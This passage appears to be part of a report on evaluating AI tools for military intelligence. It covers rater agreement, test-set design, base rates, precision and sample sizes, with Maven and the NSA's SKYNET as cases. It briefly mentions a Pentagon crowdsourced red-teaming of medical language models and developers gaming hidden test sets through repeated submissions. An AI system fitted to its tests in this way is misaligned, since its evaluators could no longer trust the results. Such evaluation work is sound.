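They agree on 170 images, or 85 percent. That sounds good, but most of the images are empty, and two people who mostly say "no" will often agree by luck. Each analyst says "launcher" 17.5 percent of the time. If they did so at random, they would both say it on 3.1 percent of images (0.175²) and both say "no launcher" on 68.1 percent (0.825²), and so agree on about 71 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

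κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often use words to describe the values in between, but the words vary by scale. The medical study *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* uses two scales, and a kappa of 0.48 is "moderate" on one and "weak" on the other. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses the more generous scale but states that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

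It is more helpful to ask where the analysts disagree. Some studies, such as *Intra and interobserver reliability of the interpretation of high-resolution computed tomography*, report agreement on positive and negative findings separately. Here the two analysts said "launcher" 70 times in total, and 40 of those labels matched (57 percent). For "no launcher", 300 of 330 labels matched (91 percent). The analysts agree much less often about launchers, which are what the tool is for, than about empty ground.

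Kappa also depends on how common the target is. If the analysts still split on 30 images but both said "launcher" to 85 and "no launcher" to 85, raw agreement would still be 85 percent, but kappa would rise to 0.70. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97 percent of the time on one item, but kappa was only 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. A unit should therefore not compare kappas from test sets with very different shares of launchers, and should publish the four counts with kappa.

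The disagreement affects the tool's score. If both analysts must see a launcher for it to count, 20 of the 200 images contain one, but if one analyst is enough, 50 do. A tool that flagged exactly those 50 images would be right 40 percent of the time under the stricter rule and 100 percent under the looser one, and improving the software could not settle which figure is correct.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the experts are right. Ma and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether an evaluation gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. Two analysts using the same faulty recognition guide could reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong about every crane. Some answers therefore need checking against evidence that neither analyst had, such as a photograph taken on the ground.

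### How many scorers are enough

Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their individual quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the gain. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, the reliability of their average is

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a single rater's reliability is 0.50, three raters together reach 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and five reach 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. The first two extra raters add 0.25, and the next two add only 0.08. The two imagery analysts had a kappa of 0.48, which is also the correlation between their labels because they said "launcher" equally often. Three such analysts would reach about 0.74. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it doesn't account for errors they share.

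In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) measured how well raters agreed when scoring written intelligence. Fifteen postgraduates and doctoral students in the humanities, with experience of marking essays, scored 64 reports on hypothetical problems. They used a rubric that the US intelligence community's evaluators apply to check reports against its tradecraft standards. The raters first trained for two hours, scoring sample reports and discussing their differences until they seemed to interpret the rubric the same way. They then scored the reports privately over four supervised days, each in a different random order.

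| Raters averaged | Reliability found | Spearman-Brown estimate from 0.366 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | – |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

The two figures for 15 raters match automatically because they come from the same ratings. The smaller groups did slightly worse than the formula predicts, and some did much worse, as the 95 percent interval for three raters (0.42 to 0.80) shows. Marcoci and colleagues rate anything under 0.40 as poor and advise using at least three raters. The formula predicts that reaching 0.80 would take seven raters.

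Improving the rubric can raise reliability about as much as adding raters. Raters agreed so little on one item, the use of visual information, that dropping it raised the reliability of three raters to 0.759, almost the level of six raters with the full rubric. A unit can find such items by trialling its scoring sheet on a few dozen examples before it recruits more raters. It can't rely on apparent agreement in training, because these raters seemed to agree by the end of their training session but were still unreliable individually.

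People wrote all 64 reports, so the study does not measure how well anyone can judge AI drafts. Experienced evaluators might agree more than these novices did, but real problems are harder than self-contained ones. Marcoci and colleagues also point out that this kind of reliability falls when items are similar in quality. A language model's drafts may well resemble one another more than reports by dozens of different writers do, in which case three raters would be too few.

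Experts may apply the rubric consistently and still fail to identify good analysis. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that respected insiders shaped the profession's standards without systematically testing whether those standards work.

Letting a language model do some of the scoring can save money. *SALUTE* (2026) compares an AI judge with two evaluators who had defence experience, on 100 open-ended answers from a defence benchmark. The judge put the answers in roughly the same order as the evaluators did, with a rank correlation between its scores and their average of 0.78 to 0.82 across the three models tested. But a judge that scored every answer 20 points too high would get the same correlation, so these results support using an AI judge to choose between versions of a tool more than to decide whether a version is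 good enough. An AI judge is also a poor check on a tool built on the same model, since the two may make the same mistakes.

### Combining the scores

Suppose five analysts privately estimate the chance that a vehicle is a launcher as 90, 90, 85, 80 and 10 percent, and the fifth analyst's estimate is low because they saw a fuel hose. The average is 71 percent, which matches nobody's view, and a majority vote gives "launcher" by four to one. Both methods leave out the fifth analyst's evidence.

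Averaging is still the natural choice for graded scores, such as the quality of drafted reports, where small differences of opinion are normal. Majority voting suits simple labels on large numbers of images. If analysts are each right 84 percent of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 93 percent of the time and a majority of five is right 97 percent of the time. In practice the gain will be smaller, because analysts tend to misjudge the same images.

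Delphi rounds preserve the experts' reasons. The organiser collects private scores, circulates them with anonymous explanations, and asks everyone to score again, usually two or three times. The other four might drop to 20 percent once they read about the hose, or the fifth might realise that it was a shadow. People may drift towards the middle just to finish, so the organiser should check that each change of mind comes with a reason. The method would be manageable for the 30 images on which the two imagery analysts disagreed, but far too slow for 20,000.

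A single adjudicator is quicker and leaves one person answerable for the answer key, but the decisions are then only as reliable as one rater's judgement. Using one works best when the dispute is about a fact that someone can look up, such as a vehicle's axle spacing. The adjudicator should see the analysts' reasons but not their names. Mixing in some of the 170 images on which both analysts agreed, without marking them, could also reveal errors that both made.

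Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether discussion or a moderator would work better than plain averaging for intelligence reports. For now, a sensible routine is to vote or average first and keep Delphi rounds for the items on which the experts are far apart.

The panel should not use any of these methods to combine answers to different questions. If two analysts find the alerts accurate and the lawyer says the proposed use is unlawful, the panel should not count this as a two-to-one vote to approve the tool.

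### Using a larger group to look for failures

A small panel is good at scoring known items but less good at imagining what might go wrong. In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office used a much larger group to red-team language models for military medicine, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported over 800 possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

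The design followed some of the rules above. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025) reports that the organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias and kept the participants anonymous. Participants wrote fictional cases that resembled their own work, which protected real patients. Intelligence analysts could likewise invent intercepts and informants' reports to keep real sources out of the test. However, the participants were volunteers, who may differ from colleagues who will have to use the AI.

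The 800 findings average about four per person. They are not an error rate, because the published accounts do not give the number of exchanges tested, duplicate findings or findings confirmed by a second clinician. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that an earlier exercise in the same programme offered a financial bounty. Bounties attract effort but can also reward people for reporting one flaw in several forms.

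The office planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for testing later products. A unit vetting the launcher tool could work in the same order on a smaller scale. It might give 30 analysts from outside the panel an afternoon to provoke bad reports from the language model. The unit could then remove duplicates and have three panel members privately score whether each remaining failure is real and how much harm it could do.

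## Building test cases for each intelligence discipline and service

A test case pairs an input, such as a satellite image, with a record of the right answer. Even a well-chosen panel can approve a bad tool if the cases are too easy or too similar to the developer's training data.

### Assembling a test set

Testers begin with the intended-use statement. Suppose an archive holds 6,000 images of the launcher tool's border district, and about 1,400 of them came from a satellite that the statement doesn't name. The testers discard those 1,400.

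Next they remove anything the developer has seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) separates data into four sets: a training set, from which the model learns; a validation set, which developers use to tune it; a test set that developers and testers share; and an independent test set, which shares no items with the others and which developers never receive. In the example, the developer has already received 900 of the images, and another 600 show the same sites in the same weeks. The manual's rule would allow those 600 to stay because no image appears twice, but a tool trained on a picture of a depot may respond to the depot rather than the launcher in a picture taken the next day. Splitting the data by place and date is therefore safer than splitting it at random.

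Another 300 images are near copies, such as two crops of one scene, and removing them leaves 2,800. Keeping them would count one launcher several times and overstate the sample size.

The testers then strip out what people learned afterwards. A caption an analyst added after a ground inspection gives away the answer, and so does a file name containing the word "launcher". Language models pose a harder problem, because their training data may include accounts of the event. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) warns that test items can leak into training data. A unit can reduce that risk by choosing events from after the model's training ended.

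Each case also needs a note of how its answer was determined, whether by an inspection, a sharper image, the agreement of three analysts or one analyst's opinion. The Department of Defense recommends data cards, which list a dataset's source, purpose, date, processing and known limits, but a card for the whole dataset won't show which individual answers are weakly supported. The origin of each answer matters more as agencies reuse their analysts' work. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency wants to convert more of its analysts' structured observations into labels for AI. If an analyst made an observation by accepting a box the tool had drawn on the image, the label isn't independent of the tool, and a test against it will overstate the tool's performance.

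The testers draw 1,000 of the 2,800 images at random. Most will be empty, as they would be on an ordinary day. Without empty images, the test could not reveal what the Department of Defense calls "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes where there are none because its training data had too many giraffes and too few pictures without them.

If one image in 50 shows a launcher, the random thousand will include about 20 launchers, too few to compare results in towns with results in woods. The testers can add more launcher images, but they should record how many, so that nobody later assumes launchers are that common in the district. They should also add perhaps 200 hard cases, such as fuel trucks, cranes and launchers half hidden by cloud, and a few corrupt files. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes self-driving systems that record data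 when the AI and the driver disagree. An imagery cell could collect hard cases the same way, by saving every image on which the tool and an analyst disagree. The hard cases need a separate score, because they are far more common in the test set than in an ordinary day's images.

### Right answers in each discipline

The table gives one test item for each discipline. Each item targets an error that an ordinary accuracy score could hide.

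| Discipline | Test item | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Two images of one clearing, taken before and after a launcher drives away | Launcher in the first, nothing in the second |
| Signals | Two calls from one phone, the first by its owner and the second by the owner's brother | Two speakers |
| Human sources | A driver's report that three launchers reached a depot, which the driver heard from a cousin who works there | A summary stating that the driver heard this and did not see it |
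| Open sources | Five articles about an explosion, four of which translate the same social media post | Two independent sources |
| Measurement and signature | A recording of a truck engine that the training data lacked | Unknown engine |
| All-source | Twelve reports dated no later than 1 March, and the question of whether a brigade will leave its garrison within 30 days | A probability in the range that the panel thought reasonable, with the two conflicting reports cited |

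Imagery test cases usually have the most reliable answers, because a ground photograph or a sharper image can establish what a vehicle was. The labeller should use the sharpest image available, while the tool should be given the image its users would see. A 12-metre launcher is 24 pixels long in an image with half-metre pixels but only four in one with three-metre pixels, so a labeller who sees only the coarser image is guessing.

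A tool can score well by detecting the season instead of the launcher. If most training images of launchers came from a summer exercise and most empty ones from winter, the tool may have learned to detect green fields. Only the vehicle changes between the table's two images, so a tool that relies on the background will give the same answer for both. Pairs that change one condition at a time also help testers find the cause of a failure, and could have shown why Simpson's missile detector, described in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, failed.

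Analysts can label only the launchers they noticed, so the answer key may omit camouflaged ones. If the tool finds a launcher under netting that everybody missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. An army can avoid this problem by hiding its own vehicles and taking their positions from the crews' logs.

In signals work, testers can be sure who is speaking when volunteers recorded the calls. Speaker labels in archives of real intercepts are less reliable if they are based on the phone used, because relatives and soldiers share phones. A tool that correctly reports a second voice is then marked wrong. Reference transcripts may also contain errors when the transcriber comes from the capital and the callers speak a border dialect. Once a radar's operators adopt a new pulse pattern, testers can use last year's recordings only to check whether the tool matches signals that are no longer sent.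 Testers should therefore favour recordings from recent months. They should also keep all recordings of a given speaker or transmitter together in either the training data or the test data.

Testers can sometimes confirm a human source's report when another source describes the same event, but confirmed reports are a biased sample because a fabricator will prefer claims that nobody can check. A fabricator can also be right for months by copying newspapers. The test set should therefore include accurate reports that contain nothing the source needed special access to know, and the right answer for these is that they are weak evidence of the source's reliability. Protecting identities can also spoil a test. If the main reason to believe a driver's report is where the driver's cousin works, it is better to invent another workplace that gives the same access than to delete the detail.

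With open sources, testers can often establish the correct answer by tracing each report to its origin. Few researchers seem to have tested tools on this tracing. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 studies and found that verification had received little attention and that the field had no shared benchmark. More than 20 of the studies named invented content as a concern, but researchers had measured its rate end to end in only one open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce.

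Palmieri and colleagues also show how much the format of a test can matter. On multiple-choice questions about cyber security, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91 percent, against an average of 72 percent for 30 human experts. Another benchmark copied the work analysts do, which is to sort a stream of reports, search further and write up what they find. None of the models tested on it wrote reports good enough for analysts to accept. Newer models have overtaken these, but the contrast is still a reason to build test cases from whole tasks.

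Measurement and signature data are the scarcest. A test range can record its own engines and know exactly what they were, but it may have no recordings of the enemy's. Six hundred recordings of three engines are also closer to three examples than to 600, because recordings of the same engine share its quirks. Testers can have the developer train the tool on two engines, test it on the third, and repeat until each engine has been the test case. This gives three results and some idea of how much they vary.

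All-source questions often have no settled answer when analysts write. Pozniak and Sania point out that governments deliberately hide and misrepresent their preferences, and that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. The eventual outcome alone is a poor answer key. If the evidence on 1 March supported a 70 percent chance that the brigade would move, an assessment of 70 percent was sound even if the brigade stayed put. The panel should therefore record the range of probabilities it considers reasonable before it learns the outcome. Pozniak and Sania recommend splitting such work into smaller tasks that testers can evaluate. Some of those tasks have settled answers, such as which of the twelve reports describe the same battalion.

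### Conditions that differ between services

Suppose the army, air force and navy all want to use the launcher tool, and testers collect 200 images that each show one launcher. The figures in this example are invented.

| Service | Conditions | Launchers | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Farmland, from a satellite almost overhead | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Air force | Mountains, from an aircraft at a slant | 60 | 54 | 90% |
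| Navy | Coast, from a ship's drone in rough seas | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All three | | 200 | 174 | 87% |

The 87 percent is an average weighted only by how many images each service had. Weighting the services equally would give 72 percent. Neither figure would help a ship's captain, whose crew would miss seven launchers in ten. Twenty cases are too few for a precise rate (the 95 percent interval runs from about 15 to 52 percent), but they are enough to rule out a rate close to the army's. Testers should set a minimum number of cases for each service before collecting any, and report each service's result separately.

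The table also can't show whether the coastline, the camera angle or the sea state was the cause. A drone flight along the same coast on a calm day would help separate their effects.

Test cases should reproduce the tempo and bandwidth of field use, which are easy to overlook in a laboratory with plenty of time and a fast connection. A tool that meets its ten-minute limit with 50 images in the queue may miss it with 5,000, so testers should replay the busiest day at its original speed. The National Academies note that many forward units will lack the constant, high-bandwidth connections that commercial AI products assume. If a ship receives heavily compressed images, the test should use those images. It should also include gaps in the data, since the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) lists sensor noise and data dropouts among the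 conditions under which AI models can fail in unexpected ways. The Department of Defense also tells evaluators to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a different platform. If the ship runs a compressed model, results for the full-size version may not hold.

Vocabulary matters most for tools that read or write text. Sailors use "contact" for any vessel or object that a sensor has picked up, while for infantry soldiers being "in contact" usually means fighting. If a summariser turned "two contacts north of the harbour" into two clashes, a navy expert would catch the error at once. Both services should write test cases in their own shorthand.

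Planning tools need cases built around weather. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, AI produced courses of action about 400 times as fast as people, but some of the AI's were not fully viable. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, along the lines of failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Someone who knows the sensors could catch such an error with a case in which thick cloud covers the target, a camera is already overhead and a radar aircraft is an hour away.

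### When nobody knows the answer

Past cases that were later confirmed are the most convincing substitute for a known answer because the enemy in them was real. But the confirmed cases may be easier than the rest. If inspectors visited the 40 most obvious of 400 suspected launcher sites, a tool that finds 38 of those 40 has passed an easy test. Past cases also show the enemy's equipment and habits at the time, which may have changed since.

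When testers stage a collection, they know what happened because they wrote the script. NIST, the US standards institute, used footage of more than 100 actors performing scenarios at an urban training centre to test software that recognises activities in video. Developers could train on one part of the footage, and NIST kept the rest for testing. Staging lets testers film rare events as often as their budget allows, but actors know what they are supposed to do, and a friendly crew will hide a launcher using its own army's methods rather than an adversary's.

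Synthetic data can supply examples of a threat that has not yet been photographed. A synthetic image might be an altered photograph, a blend of several real ones or the output of a simulation. The Department of Defense warns that a model learns correlations, so a synthetic image is useful only if it reproduces the relevant correlations found in reality. Developers rarely know beforehand which correlations are relevant. For example, if every simulated launcher casts a perfectly sharp shadow, the tool may come to depend on sharp shadows to identify launchers.

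One way to check synthetic images is principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which a dataset varies most. Testers run it separately on real and synthetic images. A large difference between the results suggests a fault in the synthetic images, though a close match doesn't prove that they are realistic. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight 'Problem-First' Approach to AI Development* (2026), Major Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the US Marine Corps, complains that systems often work poorly once deployed because synthetic laboratory data is orderly, while real data is messy and keeps changing.

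Scoring a tool against expert consensus is possible for almost any case, but it measures only whether the tool agrees with analysts. A tool that outperformed them would lose marks on the images where it was right and they were wrong. Consensus cases also tend to be easy, because analysts disagree about the hard ones.

A test set can mix all four kinds if the testers score each separately. If the launcher tool finds 95 percent of synthetic launchers but only 70 percent of staged ones in the same terrain, the synthetic images may well be too clean. The unit should plan on the lower figure until it knows whether they are.

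### Cases that the developer may not see

Secrecy limits who can look at the test set. The developer's engineers may lack security clearances, and an allied expert may not be allowed to see reports from a particular source. The set as a whole can be more sensitive than any item in it, since a list of the launchers that a tool missed would show an enemy how to hide its own.

A developer can instead package the tool with everything it needs to run and send it to the agency that holds the data. The agency runs it on a network with no outside connection and returns only the scores. NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* (2024) describes this arrangement for software that identifies voices, using recordings that developers cannot access during or after the test. Developers and NIST first run the software on a shared sample and compare the outputs. The engineers can't watch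 the real run, so without this check a faulty installation could be mistaken for a bad model.

NIST uses this method for fingerprints. In March 2026 it ran every active algorithm in its evaluation on more than 2,000 prints that it had never released, according to ELFT (2026). The project that collected the prints also produced a public research database, so a hidden set like this remains a fair test only if none of its prints come from people in the public one.

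NIST has since launched a broader service in which one organisation supplies hidden data and another supplies models. An intelligence agency could use it only for unclassified stand-ins, because NIST protects what it receives as controlled unclassified information. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that results on its tasks may not apply to new ones.

A developer can fit a tool to hidden test cases without seeing them, for example by submitting 50 versions, getting a score for each, and keeping the changes that raise the score. Limiting the number of submissions and adding new cases both help. The Department of Defense already expects independent test sets to grow over time.

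Too little feedback is also a problem. A developer who learns only that the tool found six of 20 launchers on the coast can't tell what to fix. The agency can let cleared engineers examine the failures in a secure room, or it can create unclassified examples that imitate them.

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration used synthetic prompts to test a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology, because the agency had to protect classified knowledge and the company had to protect its users' data. Anthropic explains that they generated hundreds of these prompts from examples the agency supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the classifier was 96 percent accurate and that the agency checked its answers on the synthetic prompts. The figure applies to prompts modelled on the agency's examples,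 and real users may phrase their questions quite differently.

The largest language models are difficult to package and hand over, and an agency that sends a secret test question to a vendor's servers discloses it. Bringing the model into a classified environment can avoid this, and US government agreements with AI developers allowed it as of May 2026, according to NIST (2026). However, the 2024 manual that requires independent test sets excludes generative AI, so the rule applies to a unit vetting a summariser only if the unit chooses to adopt it.

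## Measuring tools that detect, classify and flag

In its first test, the launcher tool correctly flagged 90 of 100 launchers and mistakenly flagged ten fuel trucks, so 90 percent of its alerts were right. If the test images also contained 1,000 sections with no launcher, the ten false alarms would amount to 1 percent of those sections.

The imagery cell then runs the tool on 5,000 ordinary images of the border district, each cut into 20 sections. One image in 50 shows a launcher, so the 100,000 sections contain 100 launchers. The tool again detects 90 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other sections.

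| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Now only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are right, or about 8 percent, although the tool works as well as before. The difference is due to the base rate, the share of items examined that really are what the tool is meant to detect. It was one in 11 in the test and is one in 1,000 in the district.

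### Misses, false alarms and precision

The detection rate is the share of launchers that the tool flags (90 percent here), and the false-alarm rate is the share of sections without launchers that it flags (1 percent). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. For a classifier, testers need these figures for each type of vehicle, because a tool that labels trucks well may still mislabel most launchers as cranes.

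People easily confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of empty sections that trigger an alert, with the share of alerts that are false. The 999 false alarms are 1 percent of all the empty sections but 92 percent of all the alerts, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a 1 percent false-alarm rate even though most of the alerts an analyst sees are wrong.

If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

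precision = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

The tool's precision would be 48 percent with one launcher in every 100 sections, but under 1 percent with one in every 10,000. Testers who add launchers to a test set can still measure d and f, but they have to calculate precision using the base rate expected in the field.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a tool that looks for rare targets. The tool gives the right answer on 98,991 of the 100,000 sections, or 99 percent, but a tool that never raised an alert would score 99.9 percent.

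A tool with low precision can still be useful for prompting. At ten seconds a section, an analyst would need about 278 hours to look at every section but only three to look at the alerts. A precision of 8 percent is above the 5 percent threshold that applies when a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, but it is far too low for nominating targets.

A second intelligence discipline can help filter out false alarms. Suppose signals analysts find missile-unit radio traffic near 80 percent of the real launchers and near 5 percent of the false alarms. Keeping only the alerts with radio traffic leaves 72 launchers and about 50 false alarms, a precision of 59 percent. The gain depends on the two sources making different mistakes. If most of the false alarms are fuel trucks that serve the missile unit, they will have the same radio traffic nearby as the launchers.

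### Moving the threshold

Most detectors give each section a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more launchers but also raises more false alarms. These invented figures show how that trade-off might look for the launcher tool.

| Alert threshold | Launchers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97 | 4,995 | 2% |
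| 0.50 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 10 | 80% |

None of these settings reaches the 95 percent that the targeting cell wants, and the strictest one misses 60 launchers. Which row to use depends on how harmful each type of error is, but only a better tool or better data can improve the results across the whole table.

A vendor that reports 90 launchers found and a rival that reports only 100 false alarms could be selling the same software set to different thresholds. Testers should therefore ask for results across the range of thresholds, or compare both tools at the same number of false alarms. They should also fix the threshold before the final test, so nobody can tune it to the test images.

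### Calibration

A tool is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, testers group alerts by stated confidence. If the tool gives 200 alerts a confidence of 90 percent, about 180 of them should be correct. With the Air Force's overconfident missile detector, only about 50 would have been correct.

Calibration can fail just because the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrate the launcher tool on a set in which half the sections contain launchers. On that set, 90 percent confidence means odds of 9 to 1 that a launcher is present. In the district, empty sections outnumber those with launchers by 999 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9 percent. Developers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but the rate will change again if an enemy moves 50 launchers into the district overnight.

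Good calibration alone also does not make a tool useful. A tool that gave every section in the district a 0.1 percent chance of containing a launcher would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find one.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a tool's true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of it making no errors in 299 trials would be 0.99^299, just under 5 percent. So 299 trials without an error support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. In general, n trials without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n at the same confidence.

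| Claim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 1%, no errors in the test | about 300 |
| Error rate below 1%, one error in the test | about 470 |
| Error rate below 0.1%, no errors in the test | about 3,000 |
| A tool at 60% is worse than analysts at 84% | about 54 for each |
| A tool at 80% is worse than analysts at 84% | about 1,450 for each |

Testers need launchers to measure the miss rate and empty sections to measure the false-alarm rate. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes about 300 launchers, three times as many as the district has. Showing that the tool is precise enough for the targeting cell is even harder if testers start from the false-alarm rate. If the tool finds 90 launchers, 95 percent precision allows fewer than five false alarms in 99,900 empty sections, or about one in 21,000. Showing a rate that low would take about 63,000 empty sections without a false alarm.

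Experts can test precision with less work by checking a random sample of the alerts that the tool raises in ordinary use. If all 59 alerts in a sample are correct, they can be 95 percent confident that precision is above 95 percent. But this check can't measure how many launchers the tool missed, because the sample includes only what it flagged.

The last two rows of the table come from a standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

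n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a test of two equally good performers would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements take large samples to demonstrate.

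Testers need fewer images if they give the tool and the analysts the same ones. The comparison then depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If only the analysts are right on 7 percent of images and only the tool is right on 3 percent, about 490 images are enough to detect the four-point gap, instead of 1,450 each for the tool and the analysts with separate sets.

All these numbers assume that the cases are independent, so 300 video frames of one launcher count as one case. They also assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, but the Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI warns that results from a particular test are hard to generalise.

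### Maven's scores

In the latest public results, from evaluations with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven scored 60 percent and human analysts scored 84 percent. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since the corps's 2023 and 2024 exercises, but it gives no accuracy figure. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking infrastructure that could measure whether the gap has narrowed.

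War on the Rocks reports the percentages but not how many images the corps used. A 24-point gap would be convincing with at least 54 images for each side. With 20 each, a test would miss a real gap of that size about 60 percent of the time.

The phrase "correctly identified objects" is also unclear. The 60 percent could be a detection rate, if Maven found 60 of 100 vehicles present, or precision, if 60 of the 100 boxes it drew were right. An imagery cell could tolerate 60 percent precision, but a 60 percent detection rate would mean that four in ten vehicles never reached its analysts' screens.

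Scores from other years and places vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early version was about 80 percent accurate at identifying people, vehicles and building types a week after its combat trials began. The sensors, objects and places probably differed from those behind the 60 percent score, so the two figures don't show that Maven declined. The review *Point, click, destroy* cites a clearer comparison from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of yellow dust.

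Probasco and colleagues point out that operators can sometimes see an AI system's performance degrade in a new setting, but not always. Their example is a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in Houston but might not recognise them in Germany.

Scores can also improve quickly. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the detectors were poor at snow and tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The detectors then began to find things, though Manson gives no figures for their performance.

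### Seven known couriers among 55 million phones

The base rate is lowest when a tool searches a whole population for a few people. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked slides, dated June 2012, about an experiment by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency wanted to find al-Qaeda's couriers by comparing how people in Pakistan used their mobile phones and travelled. It had records on about 55 million phones and knew of seven that belonged to couriers.

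The NSA held back one courier's phone at a time, trained a model on the other six and on random phones, and checked whether the model could find the seventh. The agency assumed the random phones belonged to innocent people. A simple model that looked for phones similar to the average courier's had a false-alarm rate of 20 percent at the setting that missed half the couriers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, cut this to 0.18 percent. The agency then added training examples from its own reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

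Those rates look tiny, but they apply to 55 million phones. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, so the table tries two guesses.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged | Precision if there were 100 couriers | Precision if there were 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also gives a figure of 99,000. Even the better model's flags would have been right one time in ten only if there had been about 1,000 couriers in the country.

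The detection rate is far less certain than the false-alarm rate. The agency tested the model on 100,000 random phones, so a false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent means eight false alarms. Across the whole population, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms. The detection rate of one half comes from only seven couriers, so the model found three or four of them. If it found four, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from 18 to 90 percent, and testing another million random phones would not narrow it.

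The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) repeats a related criticism by Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who objected that there were very few known terrorists to train and test on and warned against using the same records for both. Holding back each courier in turn largely avoids reusing records, but it doesn't fix the small sample. The seven couriers may also have known one another or worked the same routes, in which case the test measured how well the model found more members of one group.

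Assuming that random phones are innocent creates a smaller error in the other direction. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, about two of the 100,000 random phones would have belonged to couriers, and a model that correctly flagged them would have been marked down for false positives.

The agency also ran its models on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. It was already monitoring 21 of them, whereas 500 phones chosen at random would have included fewer than one. This is good evidence that the models found something the agency cared about, but weaker evidence that they found couriers, because the NSA monitors phones for many reasons and some of the 21 may have been among the training examples taken from its reports.

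The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera. A journalist who interviews al-Qaeda's leaders may travel much as a courier does. The alert was false if the aim was to find people who carry the group's messages, but arguably correct if the aim was to find people who might lead the agency to al-Qaeda's leaders. The score is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to specify the aim in the scoring rule.

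The slides do not support the title of the Hacker News article. They describe the results as preliminary and contain no evidence that anyone chose drone targets from the model's output alone. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls that unlikely and says such analysis was more probably one of several sources.

### What a sample check of Lavender could show

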